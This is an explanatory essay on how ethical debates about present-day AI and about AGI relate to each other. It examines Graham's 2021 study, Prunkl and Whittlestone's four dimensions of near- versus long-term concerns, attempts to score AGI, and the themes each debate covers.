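# How ethical debate about AI in general and ethical debate about AGI affect each other

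## The claim that the two debates inform each other

Most ethical debate about artificial intelligence (AI) concerns systems already in use, such as programs that score loan applications. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, has its own ethics literature, which covers what such a machine might do to people and whether people might owe it anything. The two debates developed partly separately, but in a 2021 study of academic writing on AGI ethics, published online in the journal AI and Society, Ross Graham argued that they help each other advance.

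Graham wrote that starting a debate about the ethics of either ordinary AI or AGI is liable to start one about the other, and that the result is more nuance and conceptual clarity overall. He thought this was especially true at a few very large companies, such as OpenAI and DeepMind, that were working on both at the same time. He made the claim in two sentences of his introduction, offered no evidence of his own, and cited Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, who had written in 2020 about the division between near-term and long-term concerns.

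Graham's study could not have tested the claim either. He searched an engineering database and a philosophy database for works on ethics that used the terms "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "superintelligence" or "high-level machine intelligence", and ended up with 81 articles and books. That is a reasonable way to learn what academics say about AGI (chiefly that it might destroy humanity). But he did not collect works on ordinary AI for comparison, so he could not see whether either debate had affected the other.

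A few paragraphs later, Graham noted that some scholars regard AGI research and development as a silo, separate enough from the rest of AI that any overlap does little to blur what the AGI debate is about. This view seems to weigh against the claim that the two debates inform each other. Graham used it to justify studying the AGI debate by itself, and added that others dispute it.

Strictly speaking, the two remarks are compatible, because one debate can influence another while each keeps its own subject. People who argue about abortion and people who argue about animal rights, for example, have long traded arguments about whose interests count without confusing the two subjects. Graham's reasons for the remarks are harder to reconcile. He expected the most influence at companies where AI and AGI work go on side by side, yet he justified a separate study by pointing to research that goes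 on apart. The more separate the research is, the fewer ways the debates have to influence each other. He also left company documents out of his collection, so his data don't cover the place where he expected the strongest effect.

### Four terms

Narrow AI is AI built for one task or a small set of tasks. A program that scores loan applications is narrow because it cannot also translate a letter. A narrow system can still be superhuman at its task, and Musser gives the pocket calculator as an example in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

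A general-purpose model is one that people can use for many unrelated tasks, whether or not it counts as AGI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is an example. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on the site One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes asking it to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, and it wrote six games for the device. He then told it to launch a business. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that alerts equipment sellers to upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues.

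No example of AGI is accepted by everyone. The most prominent candidate is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might look back on this model as the moment AGI was created. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said flatly that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

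Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in using the word for an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Any example has to be hypothetical, such as a single system that outdoes the best mathematicians, negotiators and physicians at their own work. A chess engine does not qualify, because it outperforms humans in only one domain.

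The word also gained a much broader official use in the United States on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. A loan-scoring program that meets that definition is therefore "Super Intelligence" in a new federal report. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

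### An attempt to score AGI

AGI is vaguely defined, which makes it hard to say which debate a given argument belongs to, and several groups have tried to make it measurable. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive skill. To test for this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. They pick ten broad abilities from it, adapt the human tests for machines, and score each ability out of 10. They add these into a total AGI score, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

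| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The individual rows are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, an unevenness that researchers call "jagged". Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage would score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia. They also concede that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, and that their examples are specific to English. The scores are old, and in August 2026 the website that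 Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only these two models, so the 57 is little guide to how Astra or Fable 5.2 would score.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind soon proposed a different measure. They object that existing efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with real people. Their list of ten faculties includes attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition. They would give the same tasks to machines and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report where the machine falls in the human range on each faculty. They propose no total score or pass mark. The choice of comparison group matters a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues give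 full marks only for mastery of all ten of their abilities, which few people have, so a machine could beat the median adult in the DeepMind sample on every faculty and still fall well short of full marks.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues never say whether performing well when prompted is enough. A machine could then score 100 without ever acting on its own initiative. Much of the ethical worry about AGI concerns machines that do, so a perfect score would not settle that worry. Burnell and colleagues make a related concession when they set aside "propensities", meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Whether it takes risks and how far it shares human values would need separate tests.

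Mollick asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and judges Fable 5.2 "almost" there. Whether a model counts as AGI therefore depends heavily on the definition, and nobody has the authority to pick one.

### Why "narrow versus AGI" stopped working

When Graham was writing, only narrow AI existed, and AGI was something people imagined. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations*, Hanssen and Nichele (2019) described narrow AI, which they called weak AI, as all the AI of their day and of the near future. They wanted ethicists to respect the distinction between narrow AI and AGI because, in their view, debates about AGI relied on hype and speculation, threatened the public legitimacy of useful narrow systems, and might overshadow pressing questions about governing AI already in use. Like Graham, they wanted conceptual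 clarity, but they expected to achieve it by keeping the two debates apart.

The leading models of late 2026 are general-purpose and already in use. On the day of the renaming order, the White House opened America.gov, a portal where people ask about government services in plain language. It runs on two general-purpose models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and MeriTalk reports that it should handle passport renewals and Medicare enrolment later in the year. Whether the portal treats an elderly applicant fairly is a standard question about a system in use, and that system belongs to the same broad class as the one Brockman places at the threshold of AGI.

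Musser sorts the cases better by treating generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. Calculators are narrow but superhuman, while the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, were general but barely articulate. On this view, AI became general years ago, and the open question is how capable it has become and in which areas. Some researchers reject even that much. Joscha Bach, who pursued AGI before it was fashionable, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn.

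AGI research has become less separate from other AI research, and the distinction between AGI and other AI has weakened too. AGI was once the goal of a small group of researchers. Ben Goertzel recalls in Musser's article that their colleagues considered anyone who talked of thinking machines "a nutcase". The largest AI companies now pursue AGI openly, with the same models that they sell. This makes Graham's claim about companies more plausible than it was in 2021, since the people who must decide how a chatbot should behave today often work for the firm that is trying to build its far more capable successor. But it does not show that either group learns from the other. It also does not resolve Hanssen and Nichele's fear about overshadowing, because a speculative worry can take up public attention whether or not the system behind it is narrow.

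### Three meanings of "spillover"

"Spillover" can refer to at least three different effects that one debate has on the other, and evidence for one effect can easily be mistaken for evidence of another.

Transmission happens when discussion in one debate causes more discussion in the other. Graham's phrase about generating debate is a claim of this kind. A researcher could support it by showing that activity rose first in one debate and then in the other, with evidence of a link, such as citations or authors' statements about what prompted them to write. A simultaneous rise is weak evidence, because a separate event may have caused both. For example, the launch of a model like Astra gives people reason to argue about present harms and about AGI in the same week, even if neither group reads the other. Word counts also have a new problem, because "superintelligence" was one of Graham's four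 search terms, and repeating his search on federal documents from after September 2026 could return many texts about ordinary software.

Clarification happens when a concept, argument or result from one debate improves understanding in the other. Publication and citation counts cannot establish this, since people also cite work they have misunderstood. The evidence has to come from changes in the arguments themselves, such as a distinction that people had missed and now draw, a bad inference that they stop making, or a prediction that someone can now test. It also matters whether the receiving debate could have reached the same point just as easily without help. Clarification can occur without transmission, as when a philosopher uses work from one debate to repair an argument in the other but provokes no further discussion.

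Crowding out happens when attention or resources given to one debate leave less for the other. A falling share is not enough to prove it. Suppose newspapers run 100 articles on present harms and 10 on AGI one year, then 150 and 50 the next. The share on present harms has fallen from 91 to 75 per cent, yet the number of articles about them has grown by half. To show crowding out, someone would need reason to think that number would have been higher still without the AGI coverage. This is easiest to show where the total is roughly fixed, as with a grant budget or the hours in a legislative session.

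Transmission between the debates need not bring clarification, though Graham's sentence joins the two as if it did. In an invented case, a city council is about to buy software that ranks applicants for public housing when a local newspaper prints an essay on whether a superintelligent machine would let its makers switch it off. The essay alarms residents, and the council, which had planned no discussion, holds six public hearings on the housing software. Many speakers ask whether the program could resist being switched off, which it could not, because it is a scoring formula on a server. Nobody asks which facts about an applicant raise or lower the ranking, or how a family can appeal. A debate about AGI has caused a debate about narrow AI, but the council understands its purchase no better than before.

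The result could have been different if one resident had learned from the essay that a machine may pursue the goal its designers wrote down instead of the one they had in mind. She might then have asked what the ranking formula rewards. Suppose it favours applicants who can move in quickly, because the vendor tuned it to keep flats from standing empty. The essay would then have helped the council learn more about its own software from one question than from six hearings.

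### Research fields and debates

Measuring these effects requires a way to tell the two debates apart. The AI ethics and AI safety research communities are easy to count because each has its own journals, institutes and well-known names, but they are only rough stand-ins for the debates. Safety researchers spend much of their time on present models. For example, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which consists largely of tests on two products that the public could already use. Ethicists also write about machines that do not exist. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, published in the journal AI and Ethics, Lu (2026) asks what would follow if a future system had moral views of its own. Lu argues that such a system would have to be able to reason its way to moral principles, act on them and revise them, and that current language models do not meet that standard.

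Counting citations between the safety and ethics fields can overstate or understate how much the two debates influence each other. A safety researcher who cites an ethicist on the failings of a current chatbot is drawing on another field, but the citation still belongs to the debate about systems in use. When an ethicist who studies present-day decision software draws on Lu's article, one debate influences the other within the ethics field. The count could therefore be low even if the debates influence each other heavily, and a high count could come entirely from people in both fields arguing about the same chatbot.

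## What separates near-term from long-term concerns

People who write about the ethics of AI often divide the subject into near-term concerns, such as biased algorithms and self-driving car crashes, and long-term ones, such as the dangers of superintelligence. Graham cited Prunkl and Whittlestone for the claim that the two debates stimulate each other, but in their paper they mostly argue that this division confuses people.

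The division between near-term and long-term concerns has caused bad feeling. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) sorted AI experts into "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who favor attention to the radically transformative AI that may come later, though he acknowledged that some experts want both. The futurist view dates to the field's early days, when I. J. Good warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves and far surpass human intelligence. No such machines appeared, and most researchers turned to narrow AI. The argument resumed after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Two years later, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the New York Times that such worries distracted from the sexism and racism that developers were already building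 into algorithms.

Baum also asked why the factions disagree. Some futurists want to build a general intelligence simply because that is the old dream of their field. Others believe that all lives count equally, including future ones. Since there may be far more future people than present ones, they care most about whatever could change the course of civilisation. Baum found it ironic that the same principle of equality leads one person to fight racial bias in criminal sentencing and another to neglect it in favour of risks to humanity's future. Presentists' motives also vary. Many are engineers who avoid speculation because they can't test it and fear for their reputations, and some of them think social questions are someone else's job.

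Baum therefore proposed distinguishing instead between "intellectualists", who want AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who want it to benefit society. Societalists from the near-term and long-term factions could then campaign together for better research norms, technical work and policy. But societalists with a limited research budget still have to choose between studying sentencing software and superintelligence, and Baum expected them to go on disagreeing about such choices.

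### Four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared published definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" to work out what people disagree about when they choose between the two. They found that writers often defined the terms by different measures. A 2017 career guide by Miles Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues as those that society is grappling with today, and long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is much more advanced. The first definition depends on when a problem occurs, and the second on what AI can do. Faked videos could meet both, since people already struggle with them and better AI could make the problem much worse.

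Prunkl and Whittlestone concluded that the two terms run together four separate questions about what a researcher chooses to study:

- Capabilities: does the work concern current AI or much more advanced AI?
- Impacts: does it concern immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future?
- Certainty: does it concern effects that people understand fairly well or more speculative ones?
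- Extremity: does it concern effects of any size or mainly the very large ones?

All four are matters of degree. AI can improve a great deal without coming close to AGI, and a harm can arrive in five or ten years, between the present and the distant future. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that researchers had neglected these middle cases because they had only two categories to work with.

A problem may be called long-term because the AI behind it is a long way off (capabilities) or because its effects are (impacts). Certainty and extremity instead describe reasons for choosing a problem. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that prioritised risks from advanced AI, said that, all else equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people and affect them more deeply. On the other side, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation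 on Mars.

These motives conflict because the largest possible harms are often the least understood. A futurist may respond by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. A 1 per cent chance of losing 8 billion lives comes to 80 million expected deaths, more than almost any present harm could cause. Ng doubted that anyone can do productive work on so remote a problem, even if the arithmetic is right, and a sceptic might add that nobody knows whether the probability is 1 per cent or a millionth of that. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that the tension between extreme problems and well-understood ones was perhaps a central cause of the divide.

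Prunkl and Whittlestone drew the two time dimensions as a chart. Capabilities run from left to right, starting with today's AI, and impacts run from bottom to top, starting with immediate ones. The AI Now Institute in New York is in the bottom left corner because it studies how current systems affect people now. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI stretches across the top because it studies the distant impacts of both current and advanced AI. The Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, where Whittlestone worked, covers a much wider area. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own research in the upper left, among the later effects of current or slightly better AI. They chose that area mainly because few others were working on it.

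They advised researchers to say which sense of "near-term" or "long-term" they mean, state the beliefs behind their priorities, and try to understand why other people have different ones. Conferences and journals could make room for debate about these differences. One model was a 2018 research agenda in which the political scientist Allan Dafoe stated his focus on extreme risks, though they wished he had explained his reasons more fully. They hoped these habits would reduce hostility, make research agendas more coherent and help people notice neglected topics.

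### Five cases

As a typical source of near-term concern, Prunkl and Whittlestone mention predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. They also ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have lasting effects on inequality. The table adds three other familiar worries. Its placements in the scheme are rough, and experts would dispute several of them.

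| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | Today's AI | Now | High | Severe for people wrongly targeted, limited overall |
| Lasting inequality from today's scoring systems | Today's AI | Over decades | Low to medium | Large |
| Emotional reliance on chatbots | Today's AI | Now, perhaps for decades | Medium | Often mild for each person, but many people |
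| Mass job loss | Better AI, but how much better is disputed | In a few years or several decades | Medium | Large |
| Loss of control over a superintelligence | AI far beyond today's | Date disputed, possibly permanent | Low | Human extinction at worst |

Predictive policing is near-term on every dimension, and loss of control is long-term on nearly every one. The old labels are adequate for these two cases but obscure the other three.

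Ordinary software can cause inequality that passes from one generation to the next. Suppose that a scoring program unfairly refuses a couple a mortgage. They rent for thirty years and have no house to leave to their children, who then apply for loans with less wealth and get low scores from a newer program. A researcher who classifies this case as "near-term" will probably check whether the program treats this year's applicants fairly and never ask about the children.

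Prunkl and Whittlestone raised this possibility as a question and did not show that it happens. They also left "long-lasting" vague. Many futurists think in centuries or millions of years, and on that scale sixty years of injustice is short. Anyone hoping to interest them would have to explain how the harm could become permanent. The Trust & Technology Initiative, a Cambridge group, suggests in *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* that biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in much more extreme global inequality. The group recommends studying the next 5 to 15 years, when problems may be close enough to prepare for but not yet entrenched. But it doesn't explain what would stop a later government from undoing the damage.

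An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most people picture it as one sudden event caused by a very powerful machine. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an "accumulative" version, in which smaller, ordinary harms weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) also treats existential risk as something that could grow out of incremental AI development, and traces part of the idea to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom noted that near-term choices might put humanity on a slow path to ruin. Both are hypotheses, but if either is right, some problems with modest AI belong at the extreme end of the scale, and the division between near-term and long-term concerns would never put them there.

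Emotional reliance on chatbots looks near-term because people already use them, but its most important effect may be on people who grow up with them, which nobody has yet been able to observe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 68.4 per cent of AI experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 50.9 per cent of superforecasters, who are people with strong records of prediction. The question was about AI in general, so the answers are only indirect evidence about chatbots, but they concern a technology already in use and an effect that may take decades.

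Whether mass job loss is a near-term or long-term concern depends on whose forecast one believes. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about similar AI, which would outperform strong professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation without costing more than five times as much. If most of the panel ever agrees before 2100 that such AI exists, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050. Part of the gap may come from timing, because the experts answered in April and May, while Lifland and colleagues wrote in November, after new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Even so, an accountant's worry about being replaced is the same under both forecasts.

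### The argument between Etzioni and Bostrom

Prunkl and Whittlestone's best example of the confusion is a dispute from 2016. Oren Etzioni, a prominent AI researcher, published an article arguing, mainly against Bostrom, that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He had asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that these experts were not worried.

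In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had attacked a claim Bostrom never made. Bostrom had written that no part of his book's argument required a breakthrough to be close, and he thought experts' typical forecasts gave too little weight to late dates. Russell, too, had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, though he was very worried. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring catastrophic climate change because the worst of it is decades away. They added that Etzioni had never asked his respondents about a threat to humanity. Bostrom had asked about this in his own survey, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

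Etzioni and Bostrom could have agreed about when superhuman AI would arrive and still disagreed about what to do. Prunkl and Whittlestone read them as disagreeing mostly about how important and tractable it was to work on its risks at the time. This seems right, though the date still matters. A distant date gives people more time, and early work may be useless if nobody yet knows what the dangerous machine will look like. These are reasons to doubt that work is tractable now, but Etzioni would have needed to argue for them separately from the survey.

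The example supports the four dimensions less than it seems to. The dimensions don't include importance or tractability, and a chart of capabilities and impacts would have put Etzioni's topic and Bostrom's topic in the same place. The simpler advice to state one's assumptions would have helped. Dafoe and Russell also found the mistake within weeks, four years before anyone proposed the four dimensions. In his published response, Etzioni welcomed their agreement that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, but said he still disagreed with them on many details.

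Ten years later, anyone who accepts either of two forecasts can no longer use Etzioni's 25-year cut-off to dismiss concerns about AGI. Lifland and colleagues expect that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI is 2050, which is also within 25 years of 2026. The comparison with Etzioni's argument isn't exact, because AGI requires less capability than superintelligence.

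### Problems with the scheme

Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that their dimensions are not independent, since very large effects tend to be speculative and effects in the far future are hard to be certain about. Mass job loss and lasting inequality show that the dimensions don't always move together. If such exceptions were rare, two categories would work almost as well as four dimensions and be much easier to remember. Prunkl and Whittlestone did not count how often they occur across AI research, so it's hard to say how much people lose by using the simpler labels.

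Some of the dimensions also need splitting further. "Extremity" covers both how many people are affected and how badly each one suffers. Predictive policing may ruin a few people's lives, while chatbots may leave hundreds of millions slightly lonelier, and a single score can't show the difference. "Certainty" likewise combines understanding of how a harm could happen with confidence that it will. People understand quite well how a machine that does office work could put clerks out of a job, but they disagree about whether and when this will happen.

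The most serious problem with Prunkl and Whittlestone's final scheme is that its "impacts" dimension combines when an issue arises with how long its consequences last, which they list early in the paper as separate things that people confuse. This mattered little while everyone placed superintelligence in the distant future, because its effects would both start late and last long. But if people lost control of a superintelligence in 2028, the impact would be immediate and possibly permanent, and it's unclear where on the chart it should go. Few issues fit in the bottom right corner, for immediate effects of much more advanced AI, in 2020, but a wave of job losses soon after the arrival of a much better model would fit there now.

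Prunkl and Whittlestone recognised that the scheme doesn't cover moral disagreements. Two people could put loss of control at exactly the same point on all four dimensions and still disagree about whether to work on it, because one believes in a special duty to people alive today and the other gives equal weight to future generations. People may also disagree about whether to put the worst-off first. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that someone who does so would probably work on global fairness or social justice. That is plausible, but such a person might choose to work on AGI instead, because they regard being killed as worse than being poor, or fear a future tyranny whose victims would be worse off than anyone now alive. As with Baum's irony about equality, a moral principle often doesn't favour either side until it is combined with beliefs about the facts.

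As AGI is forecast to arrive sooner, the link between caring about it and caring about distant generations weakens. Someone who cares only about people now alive had little reason to worry about AGI expected in 2100, but has an obvious reason to worry about AGI expected in 2030.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposed giving up the terms "near-term" and "long-term". Häggström observed that as late as 2020 and 2021, forecasters tended to expect the decisive advance in AI to be decades away, and the most respected analysis of the period had a median of about 30 years. By mid-2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. Calling an event "long-term" is confusing when many leading experts think it may happen within the decade. Lifland and colleagues' forecast strengthens this argument, but the argument holds even if they are wrong. As long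 as serious forecasters disagree by more than twenty years about when AGI will come, "long-term" is a poor label because it presupposes an answer.

Häggström's objection also weakens part of Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme. They treated capabilities as a kind of time horizon, with advanced AI at the far end, which works only if advanced AI is far off. The capabilities dimension is still usable if it measures only how capable the AI is and the date is forecast separately. Häggström preferred to speak of AI ethics and AI safety, and said that safety work stands out mainly for its focus on existential risk. This avoids the problem with dates, but it again sorts the work into two groups, now divided mostly by how extreme the impacts are.

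The older vocabulary still caused confusion after 2020. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives the example of Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, who criticised the focus on existential risk around the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Gomez used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably, and contrasted them with "immediate" and "tangible" risks. His wording mixed up how extreme, how distant and how certain the risks were, as Prunkl and Whittlestone had warned could happen.

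### Whether the paper supports Graham's claim

Graham needed evidence that debate about either AI or AGI tends to start debate about the other and to make both debates clearer. Prunkl and Whittlestone offer none, because they analysed definitions and did not trace how any argument passed from one debate to the other. They hoped that clearer terms would lead to better discussion and more collaboration, whereas Graham expected more discussion to lead to clearer terms. Both could be true, but evidence that clearer terms improve discussion would not show that more discussion makes terms clearer.

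Their subject also differs from Graham's. AI and AGI differ in capability, which is only one of the four dimensions, and the paper's main lesson is that this difference doesn't consistently match differences in the other three. Even the disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was part of the AGI debate, since both were writing about superintelligence. The contact the paper describes between the two camps is mostly hostile. One side calls the other's concerns a distraction, and some on the other side reply that their own problems are far larger than any others.

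Baum would have been a better citation for half of the claim. Baum says the burst of attention to superintelligence after 2014 provoked a backlash, and gives the example of Crawford's article, which begins with the supposed threat from superintelligent machines and then turns to discrimination by existing ones. Here the AGI debate seems to have influenced the debate about present systems. But this is a single case, and Crawford might well have written about discrimination anyway. A complaint that superintelligence is a distraction also doesn't show that anyone on either side came to understand their own subject better.

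The citation does support a weaker claim, that people in the two debates could work together more easily if they said what they meant. That was a reasonable hope in 2020, but *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) still classed 95.4 per cent of the AI safety and AI ethics papers it studied as disengaged from the tensions between the two fields.

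## What each debate worries about

An argument from one debate can help the other only if it bears on something people there discuss, so we first need to know which topics the debates share. Graham's study helps here because it shows what academics had written about the ethics of AGI by about 2019.

### Seven themes in the AGI debate

Graham wanted to compare "technicians", from fields such as computer science and physics, with people in philosophy and nearby disciplines such as theology. Academics usually begin a literature search in their own discipline's database, so he used Engineering Village to represent the first group and PhilPapers to represent the second. In May 2019 he compared the subject categories maintained by each database's editors with keyword searches. The categories contained everything the searches returned, and more, so he started from them. After discarding duplicates,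 unpublished work and three irrelevant articles, he had 38 technical texts, 39 from philosophy and nearby disciplines, and 4 that appeared in both databases.

He coded the texts himself, labelling each passage on ethics and building themes from the labels instead of starting with a list. A text counted towards a theme if at least one paragraph argued for the relevant view. He reported only the seven themes he considered most significant, so the texts may also have raised other topics.

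Both groups treated existential risk as the central issue. They feared that a self-improving machine might destroy humanity through indifference or by accident. Because extinction is irreversible, they wanted to judge the risk mainly by how severe it would be, even if it was unlikely. They also thought AGI might help prevent other disasters, such as severe climate change.

The groups agreed on three further themes. The first was duties to future people, who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Some writers added that AGI might create vast numbers of conscious minds at almost no cost, and that if even a small fraction of them lived in misery, their suffering could exceed all the suffering in Earth's history so far. The second theme was consciousness, and whether a conscious AGI would be responsible for its actions or could suffer. Graham described the agreement on this theme as shared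 uncertainty, since neither group claimed to know. The third was human identity, and at what point people who add machine parts to their bodies or minds to keep up with AGI would stop being human.

Technicians and writers on the philosophy side disagreed about who should govern AGI. The technicians wanted to give technical experts more authority because they thought politicians were short-sighted and the public poorly informed. The writers on the philosophy side favored a more democratic approach. They pointed out that new technologies have not benefited everyone equally, and some doubted that anyone can be an expert on AGI before it exists.

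Technicians and philosophers also disagreed about moral theory. Deontology judges actions by rules and duties, while utilitarianism judges them by how much good they produce overall. Graham had predicted that technicians would prefer to judge by consequences and philosophers by duties. In fact, both groups criticised utilitarianism, and technicians were more favourable to deontology than philosophers were. Ben Goertzel and a co-author, for example, wanted an AGI to ask whether an action would still be acceptable if the people involved swapped places. Philosophers worried that a machine would obey the wording of a rule and defeat its purpose. Graham suggested that technicians like rules because computers run on them, but he proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

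The final disagreement was about whether AGI could discover moral facts, which technicians found more plausible than philosophers did. Graham's other main predictions were right. Technicians favoured rule by experts, and both groups stressed existential risk.

The contrasts between the groups are less reliable than the points of agreement, because Graham sorted texts by database and not by their authors' professions. He quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in both groups, expressing nearly the same opinion. Yampolskiy appears as a technician who says that no set of rules can cover every situation, and then as an example of what philosophers think, saying that explicit rules are unlikely to serve their purpose. Articles from a single 2014 issue of the Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence also ended up in different groups. With about 40 texts in each group,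 a few such cases could change the comparison.

Since Graham collected only writing about AGI, the other half of the comparison has to come from elsewhere.

### What AI ethics covers

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI from companies, governments and other organisations. They found eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency was the most common, in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Avoiding harm and responsibility each appeared in 60, and privacy in 47. Sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6) were the least common. Where the guidelines defined harm, it mostly meant discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury.

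These principles can conflict. To make a program less biased, a company may need more data about more kinds of people, but respecting privacy may mean giving those people more control over their data. Jobin and colleagues concluded that the guidelines were far more alike in the principles they named than in what they recommended doing about them. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) describes two later counts that produced similar lists. Transparency, privacy and accountability dominated in one study of 70 guidelines, and another study of 200 found 17 principles.

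AGI rarely came up in the early AI ethics guidelines. Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 of them in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* and reported that none discussed a malevolent AGI, existential threats or machine consciousness. The claim about existential threats is too strong, because the 21 included the Asilomar AI Principles (Future of Life Institute, 2017), which call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks. They also included OpenAI's charter, which is largely about AGI.

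Hagendorff suggested that AGI was missing from the guidelines because most people who wrote them came from computing, where experts generally considered the idea rather absurd. This is doubtful, since Graham found almost as many texts on AGI ethics in the engineering database as in the philosophy one. A simpler explanation is that organisations write guidelines for products they make or use, and no AGI existed in 2019.

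An academic survey is a fairer comparison with Graham's articles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, revised in 2026, divides the main debates into ten sections. Most are about familiar problems such as privacy, manipulation, opaque decisions, bias, care robots and autonomous weapons. One section covers moral status and responsibility, and another covers superintelligence and existential risk. The leading reference work on AI ethics therefore treats the AGI debate as part of its subject, but as a "long-term" addition to the rest. It also suggests that superintelligence may seem more important to people in rich and peaceful societies.

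Other authors still leave AGI out. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) does not cover the existential risk posed by AGI because that debate is about systems that become radically unlike humans, whereas the article is about chatbots that people experience as human-like. This limit is sensible, but the same general-purpose model can raise both kinds of question.

### Shared topics with different questions

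The table compares Graham's themes with the topics in the encyclopedia and the guidelines. The middle column describes the AGI debate as Graham found it, so newer work may have filled some of the gaps.

| Topic | Question about AGI | Question about systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Could a machine destroy humanity? | Hardly arises |
| Human identity | When does someone who merges with a machine stop being human? | Hardly arises |
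| Privacy | Not among Graham's themes | Who may collect and use personal data? |
| Fairness | Will everyone share the benefits? | Does a program treat some groups worse? |
| Opacity | Can people understand a mind superior to theirs? | Can a rejected applicant find out why? |
| Responsibility | Would a conscious machine be to blame for its actions? | Which of the people involved is to blame? |
| Future people | Will there be any? | What sort of environment will they inherit? |
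| Moral theory | Should AGI follow rules or maximise good results? | How should a self-driving car distribute risk? |

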